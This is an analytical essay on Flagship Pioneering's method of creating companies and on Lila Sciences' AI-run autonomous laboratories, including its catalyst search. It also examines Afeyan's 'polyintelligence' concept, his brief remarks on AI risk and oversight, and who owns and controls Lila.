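# Noubar Afeyan, Flagship Pioneering and the place of Lila Sciences in its portfolio

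## How Flagship Pioneering creates companies, and how Lila came out of it

Flagship Pioneering is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that invents, funds and builds other companies, most of them in biotechnology. Noubar Afeyan founded it in 2000 and is its chief executive. The best known is Moderna, the maker of an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19, which Afeyan co-founded and was still chairing in November 2025. Lila Sciences, a younger Flagship company, connects AI models to robotic laboratories. Its stated aim is "scientific superintelligence", meaning AI that carries out every step of the scientific method better than people do. Lila's launch announcement in March 2025 listed Afeyan as co-founder and chairman (Lila Sciences, 2025).

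Afeyan, an engineer, started PerSeptive Biosystems in 1987 and ran it for ten years. The company made instruments for protein research. During that time he began co-founding other companies, and he came to think that one team could start many at once, using a method it could teach and improve. He gave this account to Gary Pisano, a Harvard Business School professor, in a December 2019 Flagship Pioneering interview, *Can Breakthrough Innovations Be Made Systematically?*

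By November 2025 Flagship had launched 118 companies in 25 years and employed about 600 people, more than half of them scientists, engineers or physicians, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson's Semafor interview, *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for ‘entrepreneuring’* (2025). The following year Flagship counted more than 130 companies, according to EconoTimes' *Flagship Pioneering Commits Initial £100 Million to London Company-Creation Lab* (2026). The London unit will be its first for creating companies outside the United States. Far fewer companies belong to the group at any one time. The Lila announcement gave a figure of a little over 40, with $14 billion of assets under management. Flagship recently raised $3.6 billion to create about 25 more, according to Endpoints News' *Flagship reels in $3.6B to create 25 new companies*.

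### How it differs from a venture capital firm

A venture capital firm raises money from investors and buys stakes in startups that other people have founded, usually around science from a university or hospital. Several firms tend to invest in each deal. Flagship also raises money in funds with limited lives and has no permanent capital, but it spends the money on its own ideas, with its own staff as founders. "We're not providing capital to anybody," Afeyan told Pisano.

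Afeyan's argument for the arrangement is about incentives. A venture investor spreads the risk over perhaps twenty companies, but each founder has only one and will do almost anything to keep it going, including putting off the question that might end it. Flagship's scientists can drop a failing project and move to the next, so they have less reason to protect it. Afeyan partly concedes the drawback that nobody outside Flagship works on a project for the first two or three years. Outside investors who might have refused to fund it do not see it until later, so Flagship's own staff have to question whether it is worth continuing.

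### From a question to a company

Flagship's process starts with a "What if" question. A small team imagines a scientific advance that nobody has made, then a product that the advance would allow, then the people who would want the product. The team writes several such hypotheses, so that the first one doesn't fix the direction, and asks outside experts to criticize them. It drops an idea if the experts show that it breaks a law of physics or that somebody has already done it. Other objections lead to a revised version, which goes back to the experts. The team does no laboratory work at this stage, because Afeyan sees no point in showing that something can be done before knowing who would use it. Flagship calls this stage an exploration and says in *Process* that it does 80 to 100 a year.

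Once the experts can no longer fault an idea, it becomes a proto-company. Six or seven people take it into the laboratory to ask what Afeyan calls killer questions, starting with the experiments most likely to prove the idea wrong. In 2019 he said this stage cost $1 million to $1.5 million and took nine to twelve months. He named laser fusion and space flight as fields Flagship would avoid, because a first test in either would cost $100 million.

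At this point the venture has a number instead of a name. In STVP's *A Process for Innovation* (2024), a talk at Stanford University, Margo Georgiadis, a CEO-partner at Flagship, said this is because "we don't wanna fall in love with it". Afeyan told Edgecliffe-Johnson more bluntly, "That way, we can kill them."

Afeyan illustrated the process to Pisano with Rubius, which began in 2013 with the question of whether red blood cells could serve as medicines. The team rejected several ways of loading a drug into finished cells and decided to alter the stem cells that produce red cells, so that the mature cells would already contain the therapeutic protein. Experts gave many reasons why this would fail. The killer experiments tested whether a virus could carry the new gene into the cells, whether the method worked with different proteins (the team tried about fifty), and whether each cell made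 enough protein for a patient to need only a millilitre of blood rather than several pints.

A venture that survives the earlier stages gets a name and a much larger budget, all of it from Flagship. In 2019 Afeyan put that budget at upwards of $25 million over about two years. The aim at this stage is to build a platform company, whose single technology should yield many products. Flagship calls these "bioplatform companies", according to PharmaVoice. In the last stage, the company recruits an outside chief executive and a board, raises money from other investors and spins out of Flagship, in many cases by going public.

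Flagship's figures differ on how many of its proto-companies become companies. Afeyan told Edgecliffe-Johnson that Flagship launches about 15 proto-companies a year and that six or seven become companies a year or two later, which means more than half do not. Flagship's website gives eight to ten proto-companies and six to eight new companies a year, which would mean that most do. The website's figures are newer and probably reflect present practice better. However, Flagship's total rose from 118 companies to more than 130 within a year, faster than six or seven new companies a year would produce, and the two totals may not count the same things.

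Moderna is the precedent that Flagship's people cite most. It began as LS18, Flagship's eighteenth life-science company. Stéphane Bancel was already a senior partner at Flagship when he became LS18's chief executive. Moderna is also the clearest example of a platform. Its messenger RNA carries instructions for cells to make a chosen protein, so the company can create a different product by changing those instructions.

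Passing the killer questions does not guarantee that a company will succeed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Lila Sciences raises $200M to accelerate autonomous scientific research* (2025), when Flagship unveiled Lila in March 2025, another of its companies, Omega Therapeutics, was going through bankruptcy, and two more, Ring Therapeutics and Sonata Therapeutics, had laid off staff and lost their chief executives.

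### Lila's passage through the process

Lila began as two projects. Molly Gibson, a computational biologist and co-founder, told the New York Times in *Lila Sciences Uses A.I. to Turbocharge Scientific Discovery* (2025) that one group at Flagship was working on new materials and the other on biology. They were trying to solve similar problems and hire the same people, so they joined forces. Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer and an early adviser to the project, gave a similar account in July 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*. He said that in the early days Lila was "9697", which looks like two consecutive Flagship numbers, FL96 and FL97, run together. The second number also appears in "fl97inc", the name of the account where Lila's scientists keep the code for one of their papers.

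Beam said that Geoffrey von Maltzahn, a general partner at Flagship who is now Lila's chief executive, had another motive. Von Maltzahn had helped create many of Flagship's companies and noticed that he was hiring the same team each time, first the machine-learning group and then the platform group. The idea was that one company could do that work for every field. Other Flagship companies have also come from mergers. Beam said that Generate Biomedicines, an older Flagship company where he had led machine learning, was one of them. In October 2026 Flagship combined three companies that already had names, Etiome, Cellarity and Empress Therapeutics, into an AI-aided drugmaker, as Wu reported in *Flagship blends three biotech startups to form Etcelera* (2026).

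Accounts of the founding date differ by about a year. The launch announcement gives 2023, as do BioPharma Dive and most other outlets. But von Maltzahn wrote in *Announcing Lila* (2025), published on the day of the launch, that the team had been building "for about three years" in Flagship's labs, which points to 2022. Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a co-founder who leads Lila's work in the physical sciences, told Latent Space that he started thinking about the idea in 2022 or 2023. Flagship explores an idea well before it forms a company, so the exploration may have begun in 2022 and the company may have been formed in 2023, though nobody at Lila has offered this explanation.

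Lila launched publicly on 10 March 2025 with $200 million of seed money from Flagship and a group of outside investors. Taking outside money at the seed stage was unusual for a Flagship company. Beam said that Flagship is normally the only investor through a company's Series A, the first large round after the seed stage, and that outsiders invest in the round after that.

Lila also fits the killer-question method badly. In the launch announcement, Afeyan said Lila's hypothesis was that experiments on a large enough scale will bring out abilities and discoveries that stay hidden at smaller scales. A team of seven with $1.5 million can show that a model picks good experiments in one field, but it cannot refute that hypothesis because it cannot afford to run experiments on that scale.

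### What Lila does

Von Maltzahn told Brodsky, in the IBM article *The scientific sprint*, that the goal is AI that does science in a way that is "beyond human intelligence at every step". Lila is pursuing this by training a general model on experimental results as well as text. It starts with a language model that others have trained and released, then trains it further on records of scientific reasoning that its laboratories have checked by experiment. Beam said these records total 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that such models process. In the laboratories, which Lila calls AI Science Factories, magnetic tracks carry trays of samples between instruments, and the model can use an instrument much as it would use software. People do the jobs that robots do badly, such as taking the cap off a test tube. Beam said the system does not yet design experiments with complete freedom.

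Lila does not plan to make its own medicines or run its own chemical plants. Partners bring a problem and pay for access and running costs, and Lila takes a share of any later gains. In September 2025 Lila had not yet commercialised a product, according to Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research*. Afeyan calls his wider scheme polyintelligence, and in it Lila represents the combination of machine intelligence with human intelligence and nature's.

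Lila works in a closed loop in which a model proposes an experiment, a laboratory runs it, and the result shapes the next proposal. One example is its search for a catalyst to make green hydrogen, which comes from splitting water with renewable electricity. In acidic cells, the catalyst on the oxygen side almost always contains iridium or ruthenium, both very scarce. A replacement has to survive in acid and keep down the overpotential, the voltage that the reaction needs beyond the theoretical minimum. In Latitude Media's *This superintelligence platform just raised $200m in seed funding*, John Gregoire, who leads physical-sciences research at Lila, called this "a good exemplar problem" because there is a single material to find and each discovery matters.

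Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts*, describe the loop step by step:

1. Statistical models, fitted to the results of every earlier round, predict the overpotential of mixtures that nobody has made yet and how much metal each will lose in acid.
2. A program that the team calls a sequential learning agent ranks the candidates. It leans towards unexplored mixtures at some points in the search and towards likely winners at others.
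3. A language model picks an experiment from the top of the ranking and writes out a reason for the choice.
4. Machines deposit thin films of mixed metal oxides, 32 samples to a batch with three compositions on each, and X-ray instruments measure what the films contain.
5. An automated cell runs each film in sulphuric acid at a fixed current for ten minutes, puts it through a stress test and measures it again.
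6. The results go into a database, the models retrain on them, and the next round begins.

The shortest cycle takes about 22 hours, and the laboratory processes about 240 catalysts a week. Machines do more than 90% of the work, and people move the sample holders between stations and start the instruments.

After 2,942 catalysts, the search had led to palladium oxides with small additions of other metals, a family that chemists had had little reason to try. The best of them, with indium and manganese, kept its overpotential below 0.5 volts for more than 1,000 hours, while plain palladium oxide exceeded 0.5 volts after around 200. The team also replayed the search on its finished data. The learning agent reached the palladium family in fewer experiments than a leading language model working from prior knowledge, which suggests that the agent's advantage came from learning between rounds.

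This differs from what Lila claimed at its launch in 2025, when it announced catalysts made of "non-platinum group metals" at a fraction of the cost of commercial ones. Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that the search had taken four months, against an expert estimate of a decade. Lila had published nothing on it then, and the New York Times reported that outside scientists had been unable to evaluate the company's work. Lila published a detailed account in September 2026, in a preprint written entirely by its own employees. Palladium is itself a platinum-group metal, though easier to obtain than iridium. The preprint's best catalysts without any platinum-group metal were cobalt-rich mixtures containing zirconium, which needed 0.55 volts and failed in under four hours. Lila may have had other materials in mind in 2025, but the preprint supports a narrower claim, that Lila's loop found a durable catalyst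 free of iridium and ruthenium. Jenewein and colleagues also emphasize cost less than Lila did at its launch. They write that the price of hydrogen often depends more on a cell's efficiency and lifetime than on how much precious metal it contains.

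## What Afeyan means by polyintelligence, and where Lila fits in it

Polyintelligence is Afeyan's word for a synthesis of human intelligence, machine intelligence and what he calls nature's intelligence. He set out the idea in his *2025 Annual Letter*, which appeared before Lila's public launch. The letter opens with Leonardo da Vinci, a polymath who learned by watching water, birds and people. Afeyan thinks "polymath" suits only human minds, and his own word also covers the intelligence of machines and nature.

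### A definition that does not require a mind

Afeyan defines intelligence as "the capacity to learn and encode those learnings" in models of the world that adapt and lead to effective decisions or actions. Most definitions, he notes, are about solving problems. In his account, an intelligent system takes in data and stores what it learns in a model, which may consist of silicon, connections between nerve cells or genes. Feedback then changes the model so that it leads to better action. This can happen "with or without intentionality or consciousness".

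Evolution passes this test. Organisms vary, the ones that survive pass on their genes, and DNA becomes a record of what worked. Afeyan also counts markets. He doesn't explain why, but presumably it's because prices move as people buy and sell, and a price can reflect more information than any one trader has.

The letter's definition is harder to apply to viruses, because a single virus particle learns nothing. Its lineage does learn over many generations, as mutation and selection change the genome, so the lineage is what counts as intelligent. Afeyan used the term more loosely in an interview with the New York Stock Exchange (2026), recorded that April at a summit in Washington. He called a virus "an intelligent entity" because it could not otherwise infect hundreds of millions of people. That criterion measures success rather than learning, so it might also include things that spread without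 learning, such as forest fires.

### What each kind contributes

Afeyan credits people with creativity and imagination, nature with "adaptive genius", and machines with reach, scale and speed. At Flagship, he writes, people and machines first work out how nature does something, then use that understanding to invent products.

Afeyan's example of ProFound Therapeutics, a Flagship company, shows how he expects natural, human and machine intelligence to combine. The Human Genome Project, completed in the early 2000s, indicated that only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, and much of the rest became known as "junk DNA". Afeyan argues that the 2% figure depended on rules people had written for recognising protein-coding stretches, so a stretch that didn't fit the rules went uncounted even if cells were making a protein from it. ProFound searched the "junk" systematically with AI, and Afeyan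 reports that it found thousands of proteins nobody had described. In his scheme, evolution had made the proteins, people suspected that the rules were wrong, and machines made such a large search practical. He says the proteins could lead to new medicines but does not name one that has.

Quotient Therapeutics, another Flagship company, better illustrates nature as an experimenter. Cells pick up mutations throughout life, so the body's 30 trillion cells do not all carry the same DNA. In a fatty liver disease called MASH, some regions of the liver stay fairly free of fat. Using sequencing and AI, Quotient found mutations in those regions that protect the cells, according to Flagship's collection of essays and case studies, *Pioneering Polyintelligence*. The mutations arose naturally rather than in a designed experiment, and they point to genes that a drug might act on.

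Afeyan also wants machines to copy nature. He describes software agents at Flagship that each collect local information and adjust their own strategies, as organisms in an ecosystem do, with nobody directing them all. Just before discussing Lila in the letter, he gives the examples of two companies that Flagship had not yet named in public. FL100 was using such agents to generate and check product concepts, and FL105 was using them to learn about mental wellbeing by modelling individual personalities.

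### How Afeyan's account of Lila changed

Afeyan introduces Lila by asking what the "next big leap" will be. He answers that machines working with other machines could develop intelligence that "far exceeds human-level intelligence". He then names Lila as a company, not yet public, that is pursuing scientific superintelligence. He does not mention its laboratories, and he gives people no part in the work.

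By the launch in March 2025, he expected the leap to come instead from doing experiments on a larger scale, which he hypothesized in Lila Sciences' announcement would "unlock emergent abilities". The phrase comes from research on language models, where some researchers reported that large models could do tasks at which smaller ones failed completely. Afeyan was applying the same pattern to laboratory experiments. His statement did not use the word polyintelligence. The rest of the announcement also gave people a larger role, with AI that would "assist scientists" and a platform that would work "with human guidance".

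Afeyan's next annual letter, *Choosing Science* (2026), came out on 12 January, according to Fierce Biotech's *'An undoing of the scientific method'* (2026). In most of it, he protests against the US government's cuts to research and its retreat from science-based policy. He builds the letter around the phrase "man-made miracle", which a former head of state had used to describe a new twice-yearly HIV-prevention injection. Lila appears near the end, this time as Flagship's way of working towards polyintelligence. Afeyan writes that Lila lets AI "perform each step of the scientific method itself", and that in 2025 it built up more than a trillion tokens of training data from its platform and two years of autonomous experiments. He hopes this will lead to miracles that are "even partially machine-made".

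The audience probably explains part of the change. This letter defends scientists against their government, so it would be a poor place to say that AI will replace them, and it says instead that AI will "help humans decode" nature. Afeyan also had a number to report that he did not have a year earlier. It measures what went into the models, and Beam's figure six months later was ten times as large. Neither figure shows whether the models gained any ability at a large scale that they lacked at a small one, and Afeyan does not return to that hypothesis in the 2026 letter. "Each step" is also generous, given the limits that Beam described in July.

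Afeyan calls Lila's data proprietary. In the same letter, he lists the lack of good data sets for scientific AI as an obstacle to American innovation, says China makes such data freely accessible, and recommends that the United States build shared data sets. Lila's data will not contribute to these unless the company opens it to others.

### Whether Lila fits the idea

Polyintelligence is supposed to combine human, machine and natural intelligence, while Lila aims to build AI that does every step of science better than people do. Lila can still be read as combining all three. People choose the goal, as when a partner brings Lila a problem, the machine proposes an experiment, and nature provides the result. Lila's training method gives nature's role some substance. The Latent Space episode with Beam and Gómez-Bombarelli describes experiments as a reward signal, which means that the laboratory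 result is used to score the model's proposal, and training makes successful kinds of proposal more likely. The model therefore learns from experimental results as well as from what people have written.

Afeyan supports this reading when he writes that trustworthy AI would free people for "more meaningful, creative, and satisfying work". *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for biomedicine. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, while AI would keep checking hypotheses against the results and record which hypothesis led to which result.

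Flagship's own writing makes this reading hard to defend. Afeyan assigns creativity and imagination to people, but scientists use both to form hypotheses, one of the steps Lila means to automate. An unsigned essay in *Pioneering Polyintelligence* calls scientific superintelligence "central to realizing the full potential of polyintelligence". It describes a higher intelligence than human or natural intelligence, with AI as "the primary driver of the scientific method". Another essay in the collection is about whether imagination itself can be engineered. If AI took over this work, people would be left to choose the goals, roughly as a customer does.

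Nature's contribution to polyintelligence is also hard to find in Lila's work on materials, which relies mostly on people and machines. In ProFound's and Quotient's cases, living things had tried variants and kept a record in DNA, which is learning in Afeyan's sense. Lila's work on antibodies and genetic medicines can draw on similar records, but its search for catalysts cannot, because a metal oxide in sulphuric acid has no history of trial and selection. Testing the oxide does show how nature behaves, but so did every experiment before computers existed, and nothing in the acid is intelligent by Afeyan's definition.

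Polyintelligence describes Lila as it works now better than the Lila its founders want. People still set the problems and do some of the laboratory work. Automated laboratories elsewhere also depend on people, as shown by the title of Sisson's Scientific American report, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026). The word "synthesis" will suit Lila less as it gets closer to its founders' goal.

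### Whether the idea predicts anything

Afeyan lists Moderna among the companies where polyintelligence is "hard at work", but Moderna was founded in 2010, some fifteen years before he presented the concept as new. Flagship's collection of case studies includes Invaio, a crop-protection company, and Harbinger Health, which develops blood tests for cancer. The case studies all follow one template: the challenge, nature's intelligence, and what the company is pioneering. Almost any company that uses AI to study living things could fill it in. It is hard to think of a Flagship company that polyintelligence would exclude, which suggests that Afeyan applied the label to a portfolio he already had.

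He makes one forecast, that experiments by these companies will "confirm that we have been too narrow" in defining intelligence. But experiments can't settle how to define a word, and his definition already covers cells and viruses.

His claim that polyintelligence allows breakthroughs "that no single form of intelligence could achieve alone" is easier to test. One could give the same problem to a team of scientists, a model, and the two working together with a laboratory, then compare the results. Lila ran a small part of this test when it replayed its catalyst search, but it compared only two kinds of software, so the result does not show what people add.

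The hypothesis about scale is the boldest part of the scheme because it could turn out to be false. Lila might run ten times as many experiments and collect ten times as much data without gaining any new ability. Zitnik gives a reason to expect slow progress in medicine. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, and methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it answers only part of the question. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Lila is betting that automation will make tests cheap. That is plausible for a catalyst that needs ten minutes in acid, but automation can't shorten the time a medicine takes to work in a patient.

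Afeyan calls polyintelligence a "guiding principle", and a principle can help Flagship choose projects even if it doesn't predict how they will turn out. It might prompt questions like ProFound's about what the rules had missed. But the letters also promote Flagship's companies, and Afeyan has a financial interest in Lila. A place on his list is also little indication of a company's prospects. Wu reported that Flagship merged three companies in October 2026, including Cellarity and Empress, which were both on the list. The merger isn't evidence against polyintelligence, because the idea didn't imply that the companies would do well separately.

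### Risk and oversight

Afeyan deals with the risks of AI briefly. In the 2025 letter he writes that AI's effect on society will depend on what people decide now about governance, ethics and bias. He warns that AI will fall short of its potential without proper oversight, so the harm he describes there is a lost benefit. He does not propose a rule or a regulator. A few lines later he asks that "the choices we make don't inhibit AI" from enabling polyintelligence, so he is warning against too much restraint as well as too little.

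Afeyan argues that because nature produces variants that fail and people learn by failing, machines will make mistakes too, and he thinks we should "embrace" them as part of progress. He includes hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models produce, which he believes can prompt new ideas. Flagship's essay on imagination explains how this might work. Raising a model's "temperature" setting makes it pick unlikely words more often, which gives stranger output, and some of that output might be a hypothesis that no person would have thought of. The essay concedes that the hard part is identifying such hypotheses.

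The argument works as long as a test follows every guess. Evolution can work despite bad variants because selection removes them, and Lila can risk proposing a bad catalyst because the acid will destroy it. Misreading a result is more dangerous because no later step is sure to catch the error, and in a closed loop it shapes the next experiment. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) reports on an agent that carried on after a small error in drug research, and asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. Afeyan does not distinguish between bad guesses and misread results.

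His call for oversight is also hard to reconcile with what he writes about human judgement. Until now, he says, human intelligence has been "the ultimate arbiter of what is good, correct, or intelligent", and human concepts have proved "wholly inadequate" for things like the immune system. He expects machines to produce ideas that people will not immediately understand, and he proposes building trust into the tools over time. He doesn't explain how people who cannot follow a machine's reasoning would know that it had earned their trust. Experiments can provide part of the answer, since people can verify that a catalyst has run for 1,000 hours without understanding why it works, but experiments cannot determine whether something ought to be made at all.

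Afeyan added little on the subject in 2026. In the New York Stock Exchange interview, he said that machines may come to understand nature's intelligence better than people do, and that nobody really knows where AI-run science will lead. On the dangers, he said only that we must be "careful of the bad that can be done with it", then turned to better medicines and foods. In the 2026 letter, he worries about a retreat from science and about dependence on China, which he thinks could leave the United States helpless in a pandemic or a biological attack, but he doesn't warn about AI.

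24/7 Wall St.'s *Moderna Founder Warns AI Agents Risk a Biomedical Disaster* (October 2026) relayed a social-media post about a "Moderna founder" who wanted urgent regulation of AI agents. The post didn't name the founder, and Moderna has several, so it may not have been Afeyan.

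## Who owns and controls Lila

The size of Flagship's stake in Lila is not public, because Lila is a private company and does not have to disclose its shareholders. Lila has announced how much it has raised and who most of the investors were, which gives a rough idea of how much of the company outsiders have bought. How Flagship controls the companies it founds is easier to see at Generate Biomedicines, which has gone public and whose large shareholders must report their holdings.

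### The money so far

Flagship led Lila's $200 million seed round in March 2025, according to *Lila Sciences*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. In September, Lila announced the first $235 million of its Series A, co-led by two outside investment firms, Braidwell and Collective Global, according to Lila's *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025). A lead investor normally negotiates the share price, and the other investors accept it. In October, an extension added $115 million from investors including Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). That brought the Series A to $350 million and the total raised to $550 million.

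Flagship bought shares in the Series A too. The other buyers included the venture firms General Catalyst and March Capital, the State of Michigan's pension system, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, and IQT, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The chipmaker Analog Devices took part "as part of Flagship's existing partnership", according to Lila's law firm, Goodwin (2025), so at least one outside investor came in through Flagship.

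Reuters put Lila's valuation after the extension at more than $1.3 billion. In September, Bloomberg's report on the first part of the round gave roughly $1.23 billion, and Axios' *Pro Rata* gave $1.2 billion "pre-money", meaning before the new cash. If Axios was right, adding $350 million would make Lila worth about $1.55 billion, which Reuters would be unlikely to describe as "more than $1.3 billion". If Bloomberg's figure already included the first $235 million, adding the extension gives about $1.35 billion, which fits better. Investors would then have valued Lila at about $1 billion before the Series A.

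In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported talks for a far larger round of about $2 billion, at a valuation of about $8.5 billion before the new money. The main investors would be NVentures and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. A week later, Fortune (2026) still gave the total Lila had raised as $550 million. The round had apparently not closed by 2 December, when Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*, cited a Reuters report that Lila was still in talks.

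Amazon's commitment is for a research programme in Lila's laboratories, and Faisal mentions no purchase of shares. Amazon will own the discoveries "through a perpetual licence", although a licence usually permits the use of something somebody else owns. Whatever the contract says, Lila's shareholders do not necessarily have a claim on what its laboratories discover.

### How much of Lila the new investors hold

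When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders keep their shares, but each becomes a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. The new investors' fraction is their investment divided by the company's valuation after the investment. For the Series A, that is $350 million out of about $1.35 billion, or 26%. If Axios's reading is correct, it is about 23%.

Lila's owners before the Series A therefore held about three-quarters of it afterwards, plus whatever they bought in the round. They include Flagship, the outside seed investors, and any founders and staff with shares. The Series B under discussion would sell another 19% of the company ($2 billion out of $10.5 billion) and leave this group with 60% to 63%. Any shares Lila issues to new employees would reduce that further.

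Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Flagship owned 70% of Lila before the Series A and bought no more shares. Its stake would fall to about 52% after the Series A and 42% after the Series B. It would lose its majority, but the stake's value would rise from about $700 million to $4.4 billion. To keep a majority through both rounds without buying more shares, Flagship would have had to start with roughly 80% or more.

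### How Flagship controls Generate

US law requires anyone with beneficial ownership of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it. Beneficial ownership means the power to vote or sell shares, whoever holds them on paper. Flagship Pioneering's *Schedule 13G* (2026) reports its position in Generate on 31 March 2026:

| Flagship vehicle | Shares | Percentage of Generate |
|---|---|---|
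| Flagship VentureLabs VI | 25,016,458 | 19.5% |
| Flagship Pioneering Fund VII | 16,827,224 | 13.1% |
| Flagship Pioneering Fund VI | 12,723,940 | 9.9% |
| FPN II | 4,340,252 | 3.4% |
| Special Opportunities Fund II | 2,777,752 | 2.2% |
| Nutritional Health LTP Fund | 987,491 | 0.8% |
| Total | 62,673,117 | 48.9% |

Generate had 128,192,484 shares on that date. Fund VII's figure includes 1,562,500 shares that belong to Pioneering Medicines 02, in which Fund VII has a majority stake.

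When Flagship starts a company, it receives founding shares for almost nothing, because the company is worth almost nothing yet. Its funds later buy shares at the price set in each financing round, as other investors do. The filing does not separate the two kinds, but VentureLabs was Flagship's name for its company-creation unit, so the VentureLabs block probably consists mostly of founding shares. The funds probably bought most of theirs. FPN II, for example, has exactly as many shares as Special Opportunities Fund II and Pioneering Medicines 02 combined, which suggests that these vehicles bought equal blocks in the same rounds. If this is right, Flagship got about two-fifths of its stake in Generate for little more than the work of starting the company.

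All six vehicles lead back to Afeyan. Fund VI is a limited partnership, in which outside investors supply most of the money and a general partner makes the decisions. Its general partner is a company set up for that purpose and managed by Flagship Pioneering, LLC. Another company, which the filing does not name, manages Flagship Pioneering, LLC. Afeyan signs as the "Sole Member and Manager" of that unnamed company, according to PortfolioSavvy, a website that reproduces the signatures. As sole member, he is its only owner, so no other owner could remove him. The chain for VentureLabs VI is the same, except that it has a manager instead of a general partner. At Pioneering Medicines 02, the sole manager is Charles Carelli, Flagship's chief financial officer.

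Of the half of Generate attributed to Afeyan, he holds only 28,798 shares in his own name, about 0.02% of the company. Most of the gains on the funds' shares will normally go to the funds' investors, with a cut for Flagship, so he has more votes than his own money in the company would give him. Many fund agreements let investors remove a general partner in some circumstances. These funds' agreements might too, but such agreements are usually private.

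Flagship and Afeyan's 48.9% stake in Generate is just short of a majority, but it will usually give them most of the votes cast. If each share carries one vote, they will have that majority unless more than about 96% of the other shares vote, and turnout is rarely that high. Falling short of 50% does matter under US stock-exchange rules, which let a company do without a majority of independent directors if one holder or group has more than half the votes for the board. Flagship's stake alone would not qualify Generate for that exemption, although Flagship's votes would probably decide who the independent directors are.

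Flagship's use of Schedule 13G is not evidence that it stays out of Generate's affairs. A shareholder who held its shares before the company went public can generally file a 13G even if it wants to influence the company. Investors often take a 13G as a sign that the holder is passive because other large shareholders who want influence usually have to file a longer form, Schedule 13D.

### What this implies about Lila

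Flagship Pioneering, LLC manages the general partner or manager of every main vehicle in the Generate filing, and it probably controls the funds that hold Lila in the same way. Lila began in Flagship's laboratories, so Flagship very likely has founding shares as well as those it bought in the seed round and the Series A.

Flagship's stake in Lila cannot be inferred from the 49% figure for Generate. Generate is older and has sold shares to the public, which dilutes a founder's stake. Lila has had fewer funding rounds, but it took outside money unusually early, in its seed round. Flagship could own well over half of Lila, or less than half.

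The same percentage stake may also give Flagship less power at Lila than at Generate. Many of a listed company's shareholders are too small to bother voting. Lila's shareholders include a few large institutions, and investors in private rounds usually get preferred shares with contractual rights, often including a board seat and a veto over selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Such terms can also favor Flagship, which could own 40% of Lila and still have the right to appoint most of the directors.

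A private company that sells shares in the United States usually files a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form names directors and executive officers, so it could help show who sits on Lila's board. It does not give shareholders' percentages, how they divide the votes or what their contracts allow.

### People with posts on both sides

Afeyan is Lila's chairman and Flagship's chief executive, and he controls Flagship's funds. Von Maltzahn is Lila's chief executive and a general partner at Flagship. A board's main job is to hire the chief executive, set their pay and decide when to replace them. Afeyan leads that work at Lila, and he and von Maltzahn are long-standing colleagues at Flagship, the company's founding shareholder.

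The usual remedy would be to appoint directors with no tie to Flagship. Lead investors often get a board seat, but Lila's announcement of its Series A does not mention one for Braidwell or Collective Global.

The overlap would matter most when Flagship's interests differ from those of Lila's other shareholders, as they can over the price of new shares. If Flagship is buying, a low price helps it and dilutes the existing shareholders who aren't buying. Braidwell and Collective Global, which led the first part of the Series A, were investing their clients' money and had reason to negotiate hard, but as buyers they also wanted a low price. Shareholders who couldn't afford to take part, such as employees, had the most to lose from a low price.

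Contracts with sister companies raise a similar problem. If Lila did work for another Flagship company at a discount, Lila's outside shareholders would pay for part of it and the other company's shareholders would benefit. Flagship owns shares in both companies, so it would gain if its stake in the sister company were larger than its stake in Lila. Lila doesn't have to disclose such deals publicly, whereas a listed company such as Generate has to disclose sizeable transactions with its directors and large shareholders.

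The hardest conflict may be over new companies. Sacra describes a Lila service called Creation, in which Lila runs a whole search for a customer and delivers tested molecules or materials. The results sometimes become the basis of a new company, in which Lila may take shares. This is close to Flagship's own business. If Lila's model found something valuable that no customer had asked for, either Lila or Flagship could build a company around it.

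Directors generally may not take for themselves an opportunity that belongs to their company. But Delaware law, which governs most venture-funded US startups, lets a company give up its claim to such opportunities in advance. Companies with investment funds among their owners often do this. If Lila has done so, Flagship may be free to take some of these ideas; otherwise, Afeyan and von Maltzahn would have to offer them to Lila first.

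Flagship's funds also have limited lives, so each must eventually sell its shares in Lila or hand them to its investors. A fund near its end might want Lila to go public or find a buyer before Lila's experiments have produced valuable results. A newer Flagship fund could buy the older one's shares, but then Afeyan would be acting for both the buyer and the seller.

None of this is evidence that Flagship has treated Lila's other shareholders badly. When they invested, they knew Flagship had founded the company, and they may have negotiated protections. Any protections would be in private contracts, so outsiders can't judge how strong they are.

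### Patience and weak checks

Lila is expensive to run because it has to pay for laboratories, robots, scientists and the training of large models whether or not it has customers. Sacra lists this among Lila's main risks and reports that a 200,000-square-foot laboratory was under construction in Cambridge in mid-2026. Shareholders who wanted quick returns might have stopped such a project early. Flagship supported Lila for about two years before its public launch, when the company had little that an outsider could value.

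Concentrated control also makes decisions faster. Flagship could join the two projects that became Lila without negotiating between rival groups of founders and investors.

Afeyan's argument that Flagship can afford to drop a failing project is stronger for a proto-company that has cost $1.5 million than for Lila, which could soon be worth $10.5 billion on paper. That valuation would make Flagship's funds look successful to investors when it next raises money, so Flagship now has much more to lose if an experiment produces bad results for Lila. Afeyan would also have to judge his own hypothesis about scale if the results contradicted it.

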